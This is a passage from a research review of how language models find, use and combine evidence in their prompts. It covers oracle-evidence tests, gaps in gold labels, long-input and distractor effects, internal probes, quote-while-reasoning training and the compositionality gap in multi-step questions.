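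The risk is greatest when the model receives only the evidence. The prompt for a harmless WikiAttack comment then contains no comment text, so a model could do well by answering "attack" whenever the prompt includes any. GPT-4's accuracy was 92% with the evidence alone, compared with 74% with whole comments, and Gemini's was 90% compared with 69%. No other dataset showed a gain of this size from removing the document.

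Elbakian and Carton don't explain how they scored quotations when there was no gold evidence, but their averages suggest that many of the SciFact items GPT-4 got wrong had none. On those items, its recall averaged 0.75 and its precision 0.12. If every item had gold evidence, GPT-4 would have had to quote roughly six times as much text as the annotators marked. Its precision was 0.84 on the items it got right, so it didn't normally quote that loosely. A scoring program that gave full recall when there was nothing to find, and counted any quotation as an error, would produce high recall with low precision. The WikiAttack errors show the same pattern, with a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.18.

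If so, in many of SciFact's 30 "confounding evidence" errors, the abstract did not settle the claim and GPT-4 treated a related sentence as proof. That is still an error of judgement, but the model hadn't found the right sentence and then been distracted by others. The absence of marked evidence may have been a hint that helped it correct itself. The hint was not always enough, since GPT-4 remained wrong on 51 of its 77 WikiAttack errors even with the evidence supplied.

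Empty gold evidence would also create part of the link between evidence scores and verdicts. A model that correctly answers "no information" usually quotes nothing and so matches the empty gold evidence perfectly, while one that wrongly answers "support" quotes something and scores zero. The link is more believable on Evidence Inference and MultiRC, where annotators marked evidence for all the labels, but it rests on only 20 and 41 errors. For Gemini, recall on these two datasets was also lower when the verdict was wrong, though not significantly. This objection applies less to HealthFC's 40 retrieval issues, because recall can only be low if there was gold evidence to miss.

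Pavlíček and colleagues left Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information" out of their retrieval scores. They then looked at 34 claims that had a definite answer but for which their system had returned "not enough information". In 33 of them, the model had received the complete gold evidence. It declined to decide in 15 cases, and in the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that an automatic check then overturned. Missing evidence therefore can't explain these 33 errors, and showing this didn't require rerunning the model. However, the claims came from the small test collections, where the evidence was easy to find.

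### Incomplete gold evidence

Gold evidence can also omit valid passages, so a model that used one of them appears to have missed the evidence. Across the five datasets, GPT-4 quoted little of the gold evidence on 369 items, some of which it got right. When Elbakian and Carton removed the gold evidence from those documents, GPT-4 answered 237 of the items correctly (64%). They conclude that most of the documents contained other usable evidence, though guesses and parametric knowledge must account for some of the correct answers.

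GPT-4 got the remaining 132 items wrong without the gold evidence. When given the evidence, it got 104 of them right, leaving only 28 on which it couldn't use the evidence. This gives little support to the idea that models mainly overlook passages they wouldn't have understood anyway.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched long documents for other text or charts that give the same fact as the gold evidence. In one report, the gold evidence for a question about voters is a chart on page 7 showing that 92% had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The text on page 7 gives the same figure, and so do a chart and a sentence on page 34. Across two benchmarks, 19.5% and 28% of questions had at least one such copy outside the gold evidence. A language model annotated these copies. Two people who checked a sample found more, which suggests the true rates are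 around a third.

Copies of the evidence elsewhere in a document can make a removal test badly misleading. On questions with a copy, GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, kept 94% of its correct answers when Yuan and colleagues hid only the gold evidence. When they hid the copies too, it kept 53%. A tester who had removed only the gold passage would have concluded that the model barely used the document. The remaining correct answers could have come from looser restatements of the evidence, knowledge from training, or guessing.

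Yuan and colleagues also rescored published systems on how well they cite evidence, this time giving credit for copies. GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it changed places with in RoBBR, grew from 0.005 to 0.021 in F1. So at least on this benchmark, incomplete gold evidence doesn't explain why GPT-4o is ahead at finding evidence.

When a benchmark counts evidence as missed, the search is more likely to have actually found it if the search system is strong. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) tested four search systems on questions from conversations and looked at the cases where the top five documents included no gold document, meaning one the benchmark labels as relevant. A language model acting as judge rated those documents as still containing the answer in 28% of cases for the weakest system and 72% for the strongest. For a question about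 why glucose meters don't react to other sugars, the search returned a document explaining that the meters use an enzyme specific to glucose. The benchmark counted that document as irrelevant, although the gold document contains the same passage word for word.

Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 62–67% of these apparent misses correctly with the documents but only 1% without them, which confirms that many contained usable evidence. As search improves, answers read from unmarked evidence therefore make up more of P(correct | missed). Comparing this figure between a strong and a weak search system could make one model seem better at guessing when it only received better documents.

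Some benchmarks' gold evidence is much less complete than others'. In *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026), GPT-4o relabelled the search results of an existing medical benchmark and found 9.11 relevant documents per query, where the original labels had 0.81. *MRMR* (2025) describes a benchmark whose annotators also checked documents against similar queries. Human auditors found that only about 3% of its top search results were relevant documents wrongly marked as irrelevant.

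*ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a fact-checking competition on climate claims, gives partial credit for abstracts not marked as gold. One part of the score compares the abstract with the most similar gold abstract. Another part comes from a trained classifier that estimates how strongly the claim and abstract together support the correct label. Partial credit is fairer to systems that find new evidence, but the classifier's misreadings then affect the retrieval score.

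Gold evidence can also include passages that don't support the answer. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) treated a passage as oracle evidence if it contained the text of the answer. But a passage can mention Paris without addressing the question that "Paris" answers. Given these passages, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B answered only 14.6% of the questions it couldn't answer alone, or about 21% with more lenient marking. Pandey concludes that small models can't use what they retrieve. Some of the passages may not have supported the answer, although excluding the lowest-scoring 15% changed the results by no more than a point.

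### How much reading the tester has already done

An oracle-evidence test can give the model a page, a table on that page, or a sentence stating the number in the table, and each leaves the model with a different task. In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds of evidence on questions about long documents with many charts and tables. They first supplied the correct pages, then added the relevant regions of those pages, and finally added the facts in those regions, written as statements.

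Giving the models the correct pages raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, by only 4.1 points. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, by 11.6 points, so finding the page was a bigger obstacle for the weaker model. Marking the regions added little for any of the four models. Writing out the facts gave all four their largest gain. With the facts written out, Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.0% and the small Ministral3-8B scored 78.6%, compared with 70.5% and 36.2% in the benchmark's ordinary test, which provides only the document.

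Most of Sonnet 4.6's difficulty was therefore in reading the facts correctly off the page, rather than in finding the page or reasoning from the facts. A tester who supplied only the pages would count a misreading as a synthesis failure, while one who supplied the facts in writing would see the error disappear and might call it a retrieval failure. Results from oracle-evidence tests are comparable only if the models received evidence in the same form.

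### Measuring how much of the benefit a model recovers

A high score with gold evidence can still come partly from parametric knowledge. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, corrects for this by asking each model the same questions under four conditions:

- **No evidence:** the question alone
- **Full context:** the question and the complete text
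- **Retrieved evidence:** the question and the passages that a search component picked from that text
- **Oracle evidence:** the question and only the gold evidence

The scores are F1 scores for the answers, which give partial credit and ignore differences in formatting. From them, Xia calculates how much of the benefit of the gold evidence the model keeps in a more realistic condition:

recovered share = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

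S_no is the score without evidence, S_oracle is the score with the gold evidence alone, and S_c is the score with either the full context or the retrieved evidence. A share of 1 means that the model did as well as it did with the gold evidence alone, and 0 means that the text it was given didn't help.

HotpotQA is a set of questions that usually need facts from two passages. On it, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.212 without evidence and 0.793 with oracle evidence, a gain of 0.581. With the full context it scored 0.763, achieving (0.763 − 0.212) / 0.581 = 0.95 of that gain. With retrieved evidence it scored 0.593, achieving 0.66 of the gain. Xia's published shares are slightly lower, at 0.91 and 0.64, because Xia calculates the share separately for each group of similar questions, limits it to between 0 and 1, and then averages the groups.

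The ratio is invalid when oracle evidence doesn't improve on no evidence, since there is then no benefit to recover. On HotpotQA this happened in nine or ten of the 38 groups for each of the three main models, always with questions that compare two things. In those groups, Qwen3-14B, another Alibaba model, scored 0.742 without evidence, 0.703 with oracle evidence and 0.825 with retrieved evidence. The formula would give 0.083 / −0.039, or about −2.1, which suggests serious damage even though retrieval raised the score. Xia leaves such groups out of the shares and reports the plain scores for all questions alongside the shares. A denominator just above zero is also a problem, because a tiny change in any of the scores can then change the share greatly.

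The share can exceed 1 before Xia caps it. On synthetic questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.98 with retrieved passages and 0.91 with oracle evidence, probably because the retrieved passages included helpful text around the gold evidence. The score with oracle evidence is therefore a reference point, not the highest score a model could reach.

Xia tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on synthetic questions and on two datasets that require several passages, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table gives the recovered shares.

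| Model | Synthetic, full | Synthetic, retrieved | HotpotQA, full | HotpotQA, retrieved | 2Wiki, full | 2Wiki, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

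All five models did better with retrieved passages than with the full text on the synthetic questions, but worse on both multi-passage sets. Every test used the same search component, which matched words from the question and returned three passages. That was usually enough for the synthetic questions. The models could clearly use the evidence in a short extract, so their lower full-text scores on those questions came from having to use it inside a long text.

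On the multi-passage questions, the search missed some of the evidence. A search that uses only the words of the question easily misses passages like the one in the Acme example that places Alder in France. Better searches brought the results closer to those with the full text. When Xia supplied 16 passages from a hybrid search, Qwen2.5-14B's share on HotpotQA rose from 0.64 to 0.76, compared with 0.91 with the full text. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Gemma3-12B came within a point of its full-text share with 16 passages from a dense search.

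So the same model can need better search for one task and a shorter input for another. Xia's data sets are also tidier than most real collections, because they include only HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions whose gold evidence could be matched cleanly to particular passages. That excludes some questions with ambiguous or duplicated evidence, the kind that caused trouble for Yuan and colleagues.

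### Behaviour and internal computation

All of these experiments change the input and compare the outputs. As Xia points out, this measures a model's behaviour but doesn't identify the computation that produced an answer. If a model answers correctly only after receiving a sentence, it may have taken the answer from the sentence, or the sentence may have prompted it to recall something from training. Both would produce the same score. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar limit when two passages state the same fact, because hiding one or both can't reveal which one the model used.

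Replacing a fact in a passage with a false one can help show whether a model used the passage. If the passage gives the wrong year for an event and the model repeats that year, the model almost certainly took it from the passage. To find out how, researchers have to intervene inside the model. In activation patching, for example, they copy internal values from one run into another and check whether the answer changes.

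## How long inputs and distracting text keep evidence from being used

A model can have the evidence it needs in its prompt, copy it word for word when asked, and still give the wrong answer. Du and colleagues tried to isolate this failure by making the evidence as easy to find as possible and varying only the amount of accompanying text.

Du and colleagues split short problems into evidence and a question. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the evidence is the problem description with worked steps, and the question asks for a particular quantity. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the evidence is the problem text, and the question includes the four options. Each prompt began with all the evidence, followed by up to 30,000 tokens of filler and then the question. They put the evidence at the start because earlier research had found that models make the least use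 of information in the middle of a long input.

The first filler was a collection of essays. With 30,000 tokens of them in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, the same number as with no filler. But its accuracy fell by 24.2 percentage points, from 63.2% to 39.0%, on a test where guessing gives 25%. With only 7,500 tokens of filler, accuracy had already fallen by 21.4 points, although the model accepts up to 128,000 tokens.

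The recitation came from a separate run, in which the model was instructed to copy the text. In the answering run, it didn't have to copy anything, and for MMLU it only had to give the number of the correct option. The experiment shows that the model could find the evidence on request, but it may still have failed to look back at the evidence when it had to answer immediately.

### Blank and hidden filler

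Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. They then moved the blank space in front of the evidence, so the evidence came directly before the question. In the last version, they masked the filler, which sets its attention (the weight a model gives to earlier tokens) to zero. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each filler.

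| Task (accuracy without filler) | Essays | Blank space | Blank space before the evidence | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers (about 96%) | 85 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| GSM8K, school maths (about 87%) | 12 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| MMLU, exam questions (about 63%) | 24 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| HumanEval, short programs (57%) | 48 | 32 | 18 | 50 |

On MMLU, the loss was nearly the same regardless of what the filler contained or where it was placed, which is the best support for the claim that length alone does harm. On the addition task, however, the loss was four times as large with essays as with blank space in front of the evidence, so distraction and distance must have contributed too. Exact recitation on that task also fell by 17 points with essays, so some of the errors could be ordinary retrieval failures.

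When the filler is masked, the model attends to exactly the same words as in the short prompt, and only their position numbers differ, with the question now 30,000 places after the evidence. Du and colleagues connect the loss to earlier findings that training leaves models better at handling some positions than others. Some of the loss may also come from the test itself, since ordinary text has no gaps of 30,000 places with nothing visible in between. That could explain why masking hurt more than blank space on all four tasks, though only slightly on two. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and HumanEval has just 164 problems, so small differences between columns mean little.

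The closed models in the study lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition task, 7 points on GSM8K, 1 on MMLU and 3 on HumanEval. Gemini 2.0 lost 4 points on MMLU and 2 on HumanEval, but gained 6 on GSM8K. The figures for Claude are hard to trust because two different tasks have identical rows and the MMLU score of 14.6% is well below guessing, which suggests that many replies contained no valid option. Du and colleagues did not measure recitation for any closed model, partly because these models sometimes refused to recite from a long input.

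### Reciting the evidence before answering

If the length of an input keeps a model from using evidence, a shorter prompt should fix the problem. Du and colleagues first asked the model to copy out the relevant text, then started over with a prompt containing only that copy and the question. One question asked what type of film "500 Years Later" and "Manson" both are. GPT-4o copied the two matching documents out of a long list and then, given only those documents and the question, answered "Documentary film".

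Mistral-7B, another small open model, gained the most. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. With no filler in the prompt, it still rose from 70.6% to 76.2%, so part of the benefit is unrelated to length.

The copying step improved GPT-4o's scores on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. The largest gain, from 68.4% to 72.4%, was at 32,000 tokens on the task that can require several documents. At 128,000 tokens, the score on that task rose by 2.2 points and the score on the other did not change. The copying step also removes the irrelevant documents in RULER's prompts, so these gains can't be credited to the shorter input alone.

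The remedy fails when the model copies the wrong text, because the second prompt then lacks the evidence. For this reason, open models did worse on RULER with the remedy.

Reasoning before retrieval can also make retrieval less accurate. In a synthetic test in *RecaLLM* (2026), models either looked up a value directly or first solved a maths problem whose answer identified the value to look up. They did well on the maths but then retrieved the value much less accurately than when they looked it up directly. They often made it up even when they had the correct key and the exact words leading up to the value. The proposed fix is to let the model quote as it reasons, while a program restricts each quotation to text that occurs in the input.

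Many reasoning models already copy a lot from their prompts without being asked. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of short word sequences in a model's reasoning that also appeared in its prompt. As the input grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, this share rose from 41.5% to 70.8% for Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0% to 29.7% for a Claude model. Recitation shortens the task only if the model selects what to copy, and this much copying suggests that some models don't select carefully.

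### Answers taken from similar text

Real documents distract models more than blank space does, particularly when they resemble the evidence. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading a passage is by giving a model a question and only that passage, which did not answer the question. They told the model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage contained no answer.

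distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

A value near 1 means the model almost always tries to answer from a passage it should reject. Amiraz and colleagues called passages above 0.8 hard distractors and those below 0.2 weak distractors, then placed one of them beside the gold passage.

In one example, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage links the song to *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor states that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though the distractor denies this. It answered correctly when given a weak distractor about other Willie Nelson songs.

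Across seven open models, accuracy was between 79% and 84% when the only passage provided was the one containing the answer. Adding a weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5 points, and adding a hard one lowered it by 6 to 11 points. Larger size helped only to a limited extent, as Llama-3.3-70B still fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor. Each test added only one passage, and a typical search returns far more.

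Better search can make distraction worse. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were the most distracting, and that adding a second ranking step made the top ones even more distracting. A passage similar enough to the evidence for the search component to rank it highly is also likely to mislead the model.

Training on hard distractors helped mostly when the prompt lacked a relevant passage. On questions from real Google searches, Llama-3.1-8B reached 49.4% accuracy overall after this training, compared with 47.0% after training on ordinary ranked search results. Its accuracy was higher when the prompt lacked a relevant passage (32.0% compared with 19.9%) but slightly lower when the prompt contained one (59.8% compared with 63.2%). The model had become better at answering from parametric knowledge, but no better at choosing the right passage.

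Old versions of a fact also confuse models. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a series of updates in which new values repeatedly replaced old ones, then asked for the latest values. Although these appeared just before the question, accuracy fell towards zero as the updates piled up, dropping by roughly the same amount each time their number doubled. The wrong answers were values that had been replaced. Telling the models to ignore the earlier text helped little.

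*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compares 39 models on the same kind of test and reports a general bias towards the earliest value. Larger models were better at recalling the first value after many updates, but size did not predict how well a model recalled the latest one. The models invented a value less than 1% of the time. A bias towards the earliest value can cause errors with a patient's record or an amended contract, where the newest entry is usually the one that counts.

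Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports a similar loss in a small test by the AI company Seekr, which asked two open models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Adding statements from other years to the correct one lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 85.0% for one model and from 92.5% to 87.5% for the other, a difference of eight questions for the first and four for the second.

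In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) ran a larger test in which models had to quote their evidence and answer in the same reply. This avoids the weakness of Du and colleagues' test, which had models recite the evidence in a separate run. Ten small open models received three pages from a company's financial filing and had to return a figure, its unit, the page and the line containing it. A program checked that the quotation was genuine and contained the figure. For answerable questions, 6,237 replies passed these checks, but 944 of them (15%) were still wrong.

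Of those errors, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions. Another 30% took a figure from the wrong column of the right line. Asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months of 2025, Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line, which holds four figures, but returned −2,874 instead of 3,145. Because both figures were on that line, the quotation could not reveal the mistake. *Fin-RATE* (2026) has a similar case, in which a model recalled the correct figures of 70% and 65% but assigned them to the wrong years.

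Letting the models reason before answering reduced such errors in all five ranked models that offer a reasoning mode, and the reduction was significant in four. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the errors fell from 110 to 61 per 1,000 replies. Telling a model that its reply had failed a check and asking again never reduced these errors. Some models just found a genuine line that contained their wrong figure.

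### Signs of the evidence inside the model

A model's internal values can indicate where the evidence is even when its answer is wrong. Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SelfElicit*, read this from attention. They let a model produce the first token of its answer, recorded how much attention it gave to each token in the text, and calculated a score for each sentence:

score of sentence i = average over the chosen layers of (average attention per token in sentence i)

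Liu and colleagues used the deeper half of the model's layers, which are its successive stages of computation. They marked every sentence that scored at least half as high as the top-scoring sentence, then asked the question again with the markers in place.

The scores were checked against gold evidence using AUROC, the chance that a random evidence sentence scores higher than a random other sentence. Guessing would give 50%, and Llama 3.1 reached 91% on HotpotQA and 73% on TriviaQA. The deeper layers gave the evidence much more attention than the rest of the text, whether or not the model answered correctly.

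Marking the sentences raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 58.9% to 68.5%. For example, when asked which team Lars Lunde played for when it lost the 1987 European Cup Final, the model first answered FC Porto, the winner. It gave the correct answer, Bayern Munich, once the sentence about the final was marked. The method needs only one extra token, so it took an average of 264 milliseconds per question, compared with 1,672 milliseconds when the model was asked to write out the evidence first.

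However, finding evidence much more accurately improved the answers only a little. Scores from the first quarter of the model's layers identified evidence barely better than chance (AUROC 59%), while scores from the deeper half reached 92%. Answer accuracy was 61.9% when the weaker scores were used to mark evidence and 64.9% when the stronger ones were used. Even with the evidence marked, performance also dropped when Liu and colleagues added irrelevant passages that made the text about fifteen times as long. They state that few of the marked sentences came from the added passages, but the paper has an unfilled placeholder where the percentage should be.

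Other researchers use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal values. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) used probes to locate the target information in the prompt. The best probe was right more often than the model's answers, and it often located the information when the model answered wrongly or replied that the prompt didn't contain it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) probed for the correct value itself. In one setting, a probe recovered it in 74% of the trials in which the model output a wrong value, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

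A probe's success in locating the evidence does not prove that the model had the answer and failed to use it. The probe is trained separately and can pick up patterns that play no part in producing the model's answer. The model could also encode that document 12 matters without having extracted the date in it. The 2024 study also picked the best of many layers, which favours the probe in any comparison with the model's single answer.

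*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) first tested the usual set-up, in which a model writes out an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Ten simple features of the visible text predicted this as well as probes did, or better. The researchers then built a task without such clues, in which a model judges where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On long paths the probe scored 0.58 and the model's own output 0.54, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On short paths, which the model could partly work out, the probe scored 0.70 and the output 0.59. So some internal information can fail to reach the answer, but less than the usual set-up suggests.

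A signal can also predict an error without causing it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), internal values from the first step of a model's reasoning predicted fairly well whether it would succeed (AUROC 0.787), but the paper's subtitle calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal". Marking sentences is closer to a causal test, because it changes the prompt and the answer changes with it. It shows that a model can use a sentence once it is marked. It is still unknown whether the model could have used its own earlier signal.

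### Training a model to quote while it reasons

In *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to recite evidence as they reason, using a method called CARE. They first fine-tuned open models on 7,739 examples of reasoning that quoted the supporting facts between special markers. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The reward depended mostly on the answer, with smaller parts for the format and for quoting text that appears in the input, whether or not the quotation was relevant.

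With the training, Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 on four question-answering datasets rose from 44.5 to 59.8. On a fifth dataset, whose passages were altered to contradict what models have already learned, its score rose from 48.1 to 61.8. Tests on Qwen2.5-7B added one part of the training at a time and measured how much of such a gain comes from quoting.

| Training | Average F1, all five sets | F1, altered passages |
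|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 58.4 |
| Examples with quotations | 48.8 | 59.2 |
| Plus reinforcement learning on answers and format | 54.4 | 57.3 |
| Plus reward for genuine quotations | 56.2 | 60.6 |
| Plus a gradual move to harder questions | 58.4 | 64.6 |

Reinforcement learning without the quotation reward accounts for more than half of the ten-point average gain, and the examples alone added almost nothing. The quotation reward added about two points overall. It helped more on the altered passages, where reinforcement learning on answers alone had left the model slightly worse than before any training. Rewarding only correct answers does not encourage a model to rely on the text over its memory, and the quotation reward seems to partly correct this.

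### How much of the effect remains in newer models

The closest recent counterpart to the filler experiments is by Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*. They put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays in front of self-contained problems and tested models that reason before answering. These are the results on 400 maths problems of Olympiad level:

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in length of reasoning |
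|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |

Gemini's drop in score is small enough to be chance, and its score didn't drop at all on a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b lost 21 points on that set, so the problem has not disappeared. Rodionov and colleagues didn't test recitation, but the models' written reasoning gave no sign that they had misunderstood the task. The reasoning mentioned the Shakespeare only briefly, if at all.

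With filler in the prompt, the models checked their work less. Most of the reasoning they skipped would have come after their first candidate answer. Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let Qwen3-32B continue it. With 16,000 tokens of filler in the prompt, the model stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases, compared with 21% without filler. The reasoning up to the cut was the same in both conditions, so the filler itself made the model stop sooner.

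Rodionov and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by instructing the models to recheck everything. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the filler still in place and to 71.8% with the filler removed, almost its score on the problem alone. Qwen3.5-27B reached only 69.3% with the filler removed, five points below its own score on the problem alone. Prompting for maximum effort lengthened the reasoning a little, but the filler still shortened it.

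*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open Qwen models on 6,550 questions about natural documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. It did not test stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra. Within a task, scores were only 1.7 points lower for fairly long documents (the 75th percentile of length) than for fairly short ones (the 25th), after controlling for how much evidence the question needed, how scattered that evidence was and how many reasoning steps the question required.

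This doesn't contradict the larger losses in the filler experiments, because even the shortest documents Qin and colleagues used were long. Most of Llama-3.1-8B's loss on MMLU occurred by 7,500 tokens, a range they did not cover. Their figures are also correlations across different questions, not the result of lengthening the same prompt. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) separated length from difficulty by asking for proofs of different depths from the same text, and found that longer text and deeper proofs lowered accuracy by comparable amounts.

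In Qin and colleagues' data, the same increase in length went with a performance drop of 1.1 points when the evidence was close together and 2.0 points when it was scattered through the document. The abstract's wording for the scattered case, "degrades sharply", is strong for a drop of that size.

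## Combining several pieces of evidence

A question is harder when its answer depends on several facts, even if each fact is easy to find and the prompt is short. A model that misses or misreads any one of them can give the wrong answer, so it answers wrongly more often than it misses any single fact.

Suppose each question needs four passages and a search finds each passage 90% of the time. If the misses are independent, the search finds all four for 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of questions. Its average recall is still 90%, because finding three of the four passages counts as 75%, even when the model needs the fourth to answer. To find all four passages for 90% of questions, the search would have to find each one 97.4% of the time.

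A search's misses may not be independent. Suppose each question needs four passages and the search finds 90% of them on average. If it always finds either all four or none, it has the complete set for 90% of questions. If it never misses more than one per question, it has the complete set for only 60%. Average recall is the same in both cases, so a tester has to count the complete sets directly.

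The model can still make errors once it has all the evidence. If it reads each of the four passages correctly 95% of the time and combines them correctly 95% of the time, it gets everything right in 0.95⁵ = 77% of cases. Multiplying this by the 66% chance of having all the passages gives an overall success rate of 51%, although no single step fails more than 10% of the time.

Such errors affect some tasks more than others. In a chain, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birth year, naming the wrong author leads the model to look up the wrong person. Comparisons are less sensitive, because a model that misreads a birth year by one will usually still name the older of two people. In counting, small error rates add up. A model that sorts messages with 99% accuracy gets all of 100 messages right only 37% of the time, though its total can still be correct if the errors cancel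 out.

Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, measured how much less accurate models were when some of the evidence was missing. They let eleven models search up to five times for each of 1,186 chemistry questions, which took one to four steps to answer. On questions that a model couldn't answer from training, average accuracy was 77.9% when its searches had found something for every step and 49.2% when they had missed at least one. Some of that difference may be because the questions with missed steps were also harder in other ways.

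### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure of how often models fail to link facts they know. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. Each question combined two simpler ones, which they also asked separately. The compositionality gap is the share of cases in which a model answers both parts correctly but gets the combined question wrong:

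compositionality gap = 1 − P(combined question right | both parts right)

The gap includes only cases where the model has shown that it knows both facts, so ignorance can't explain its failure. Larger GPT-3 models did not have a smaller gap. Their accuracy on the simple questions rose faster than their accuracy on the combined ones, as *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) recounts.

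Press and colleagues also tested a remedy called self-ask, in which the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats this until it can answer the original question. On three sets of multi-step questions, self-ask scored a few percentage points higher than chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning. With self-ask, the model can also send each follow-up question to a search engine.

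In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap again on newer models. Their tasks included finding the birth year of a book's author and the capital of the country a park is in. The first two rows below compare models of different sizes, and the last two compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model from the same developer.

| Models compared | Gap |
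|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% and 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% and 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% and 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% and 18% |

This time the gap did shrink as models got larger, but with diminishing returns, and it was no smaller for the largest Llama model than for the 70-billion-parameter one. The figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-3, because Khandelwal and Pavlick gave the models ten worked examples, such as book titles followed by years, and then a new title instead of a full question. Some failures may therefore come from misunderstanding the task. The reasoning models were also limited to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, which may have hurt their performance.

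A model can also correctly answer a question that combines two facts without linking them. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate fact in the internal values of a small Llama model. When the model was asked for the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in those values before the Spanish word did. When it was asked for the birth year of a film's director, it often gave the right year with no detectable trace of the director. It may have learned a direct association between the film and the year.

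Tests that supply documents have a similar weakness. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) examined HotpotQA, the question set used in several experiments described earlier. Only 27% of the questions meant to require linking two paragraphs through a shared name actually required the link. For example, one question used a role in the film *Kiss and Tell* to identify an actress with a government position. A model could ignore the film if the supplied text mentioned only one such actress. A high score on HotpotQA is therefore weaker evidence that a model can link paragraphs than the design of the questions suggests.

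### Linking facts without writing out the steps

When a model answers immediately, it has to find the intermediate fact and use it without writing it down. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this ability with invented facts, so that no model could have memorized the combined answer. They trained GPT-4o and three smaller models on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

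All four models recalled the separate facts well and usually linked them when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance, even though the training included 450 worked cases of the same kind of question about other people.

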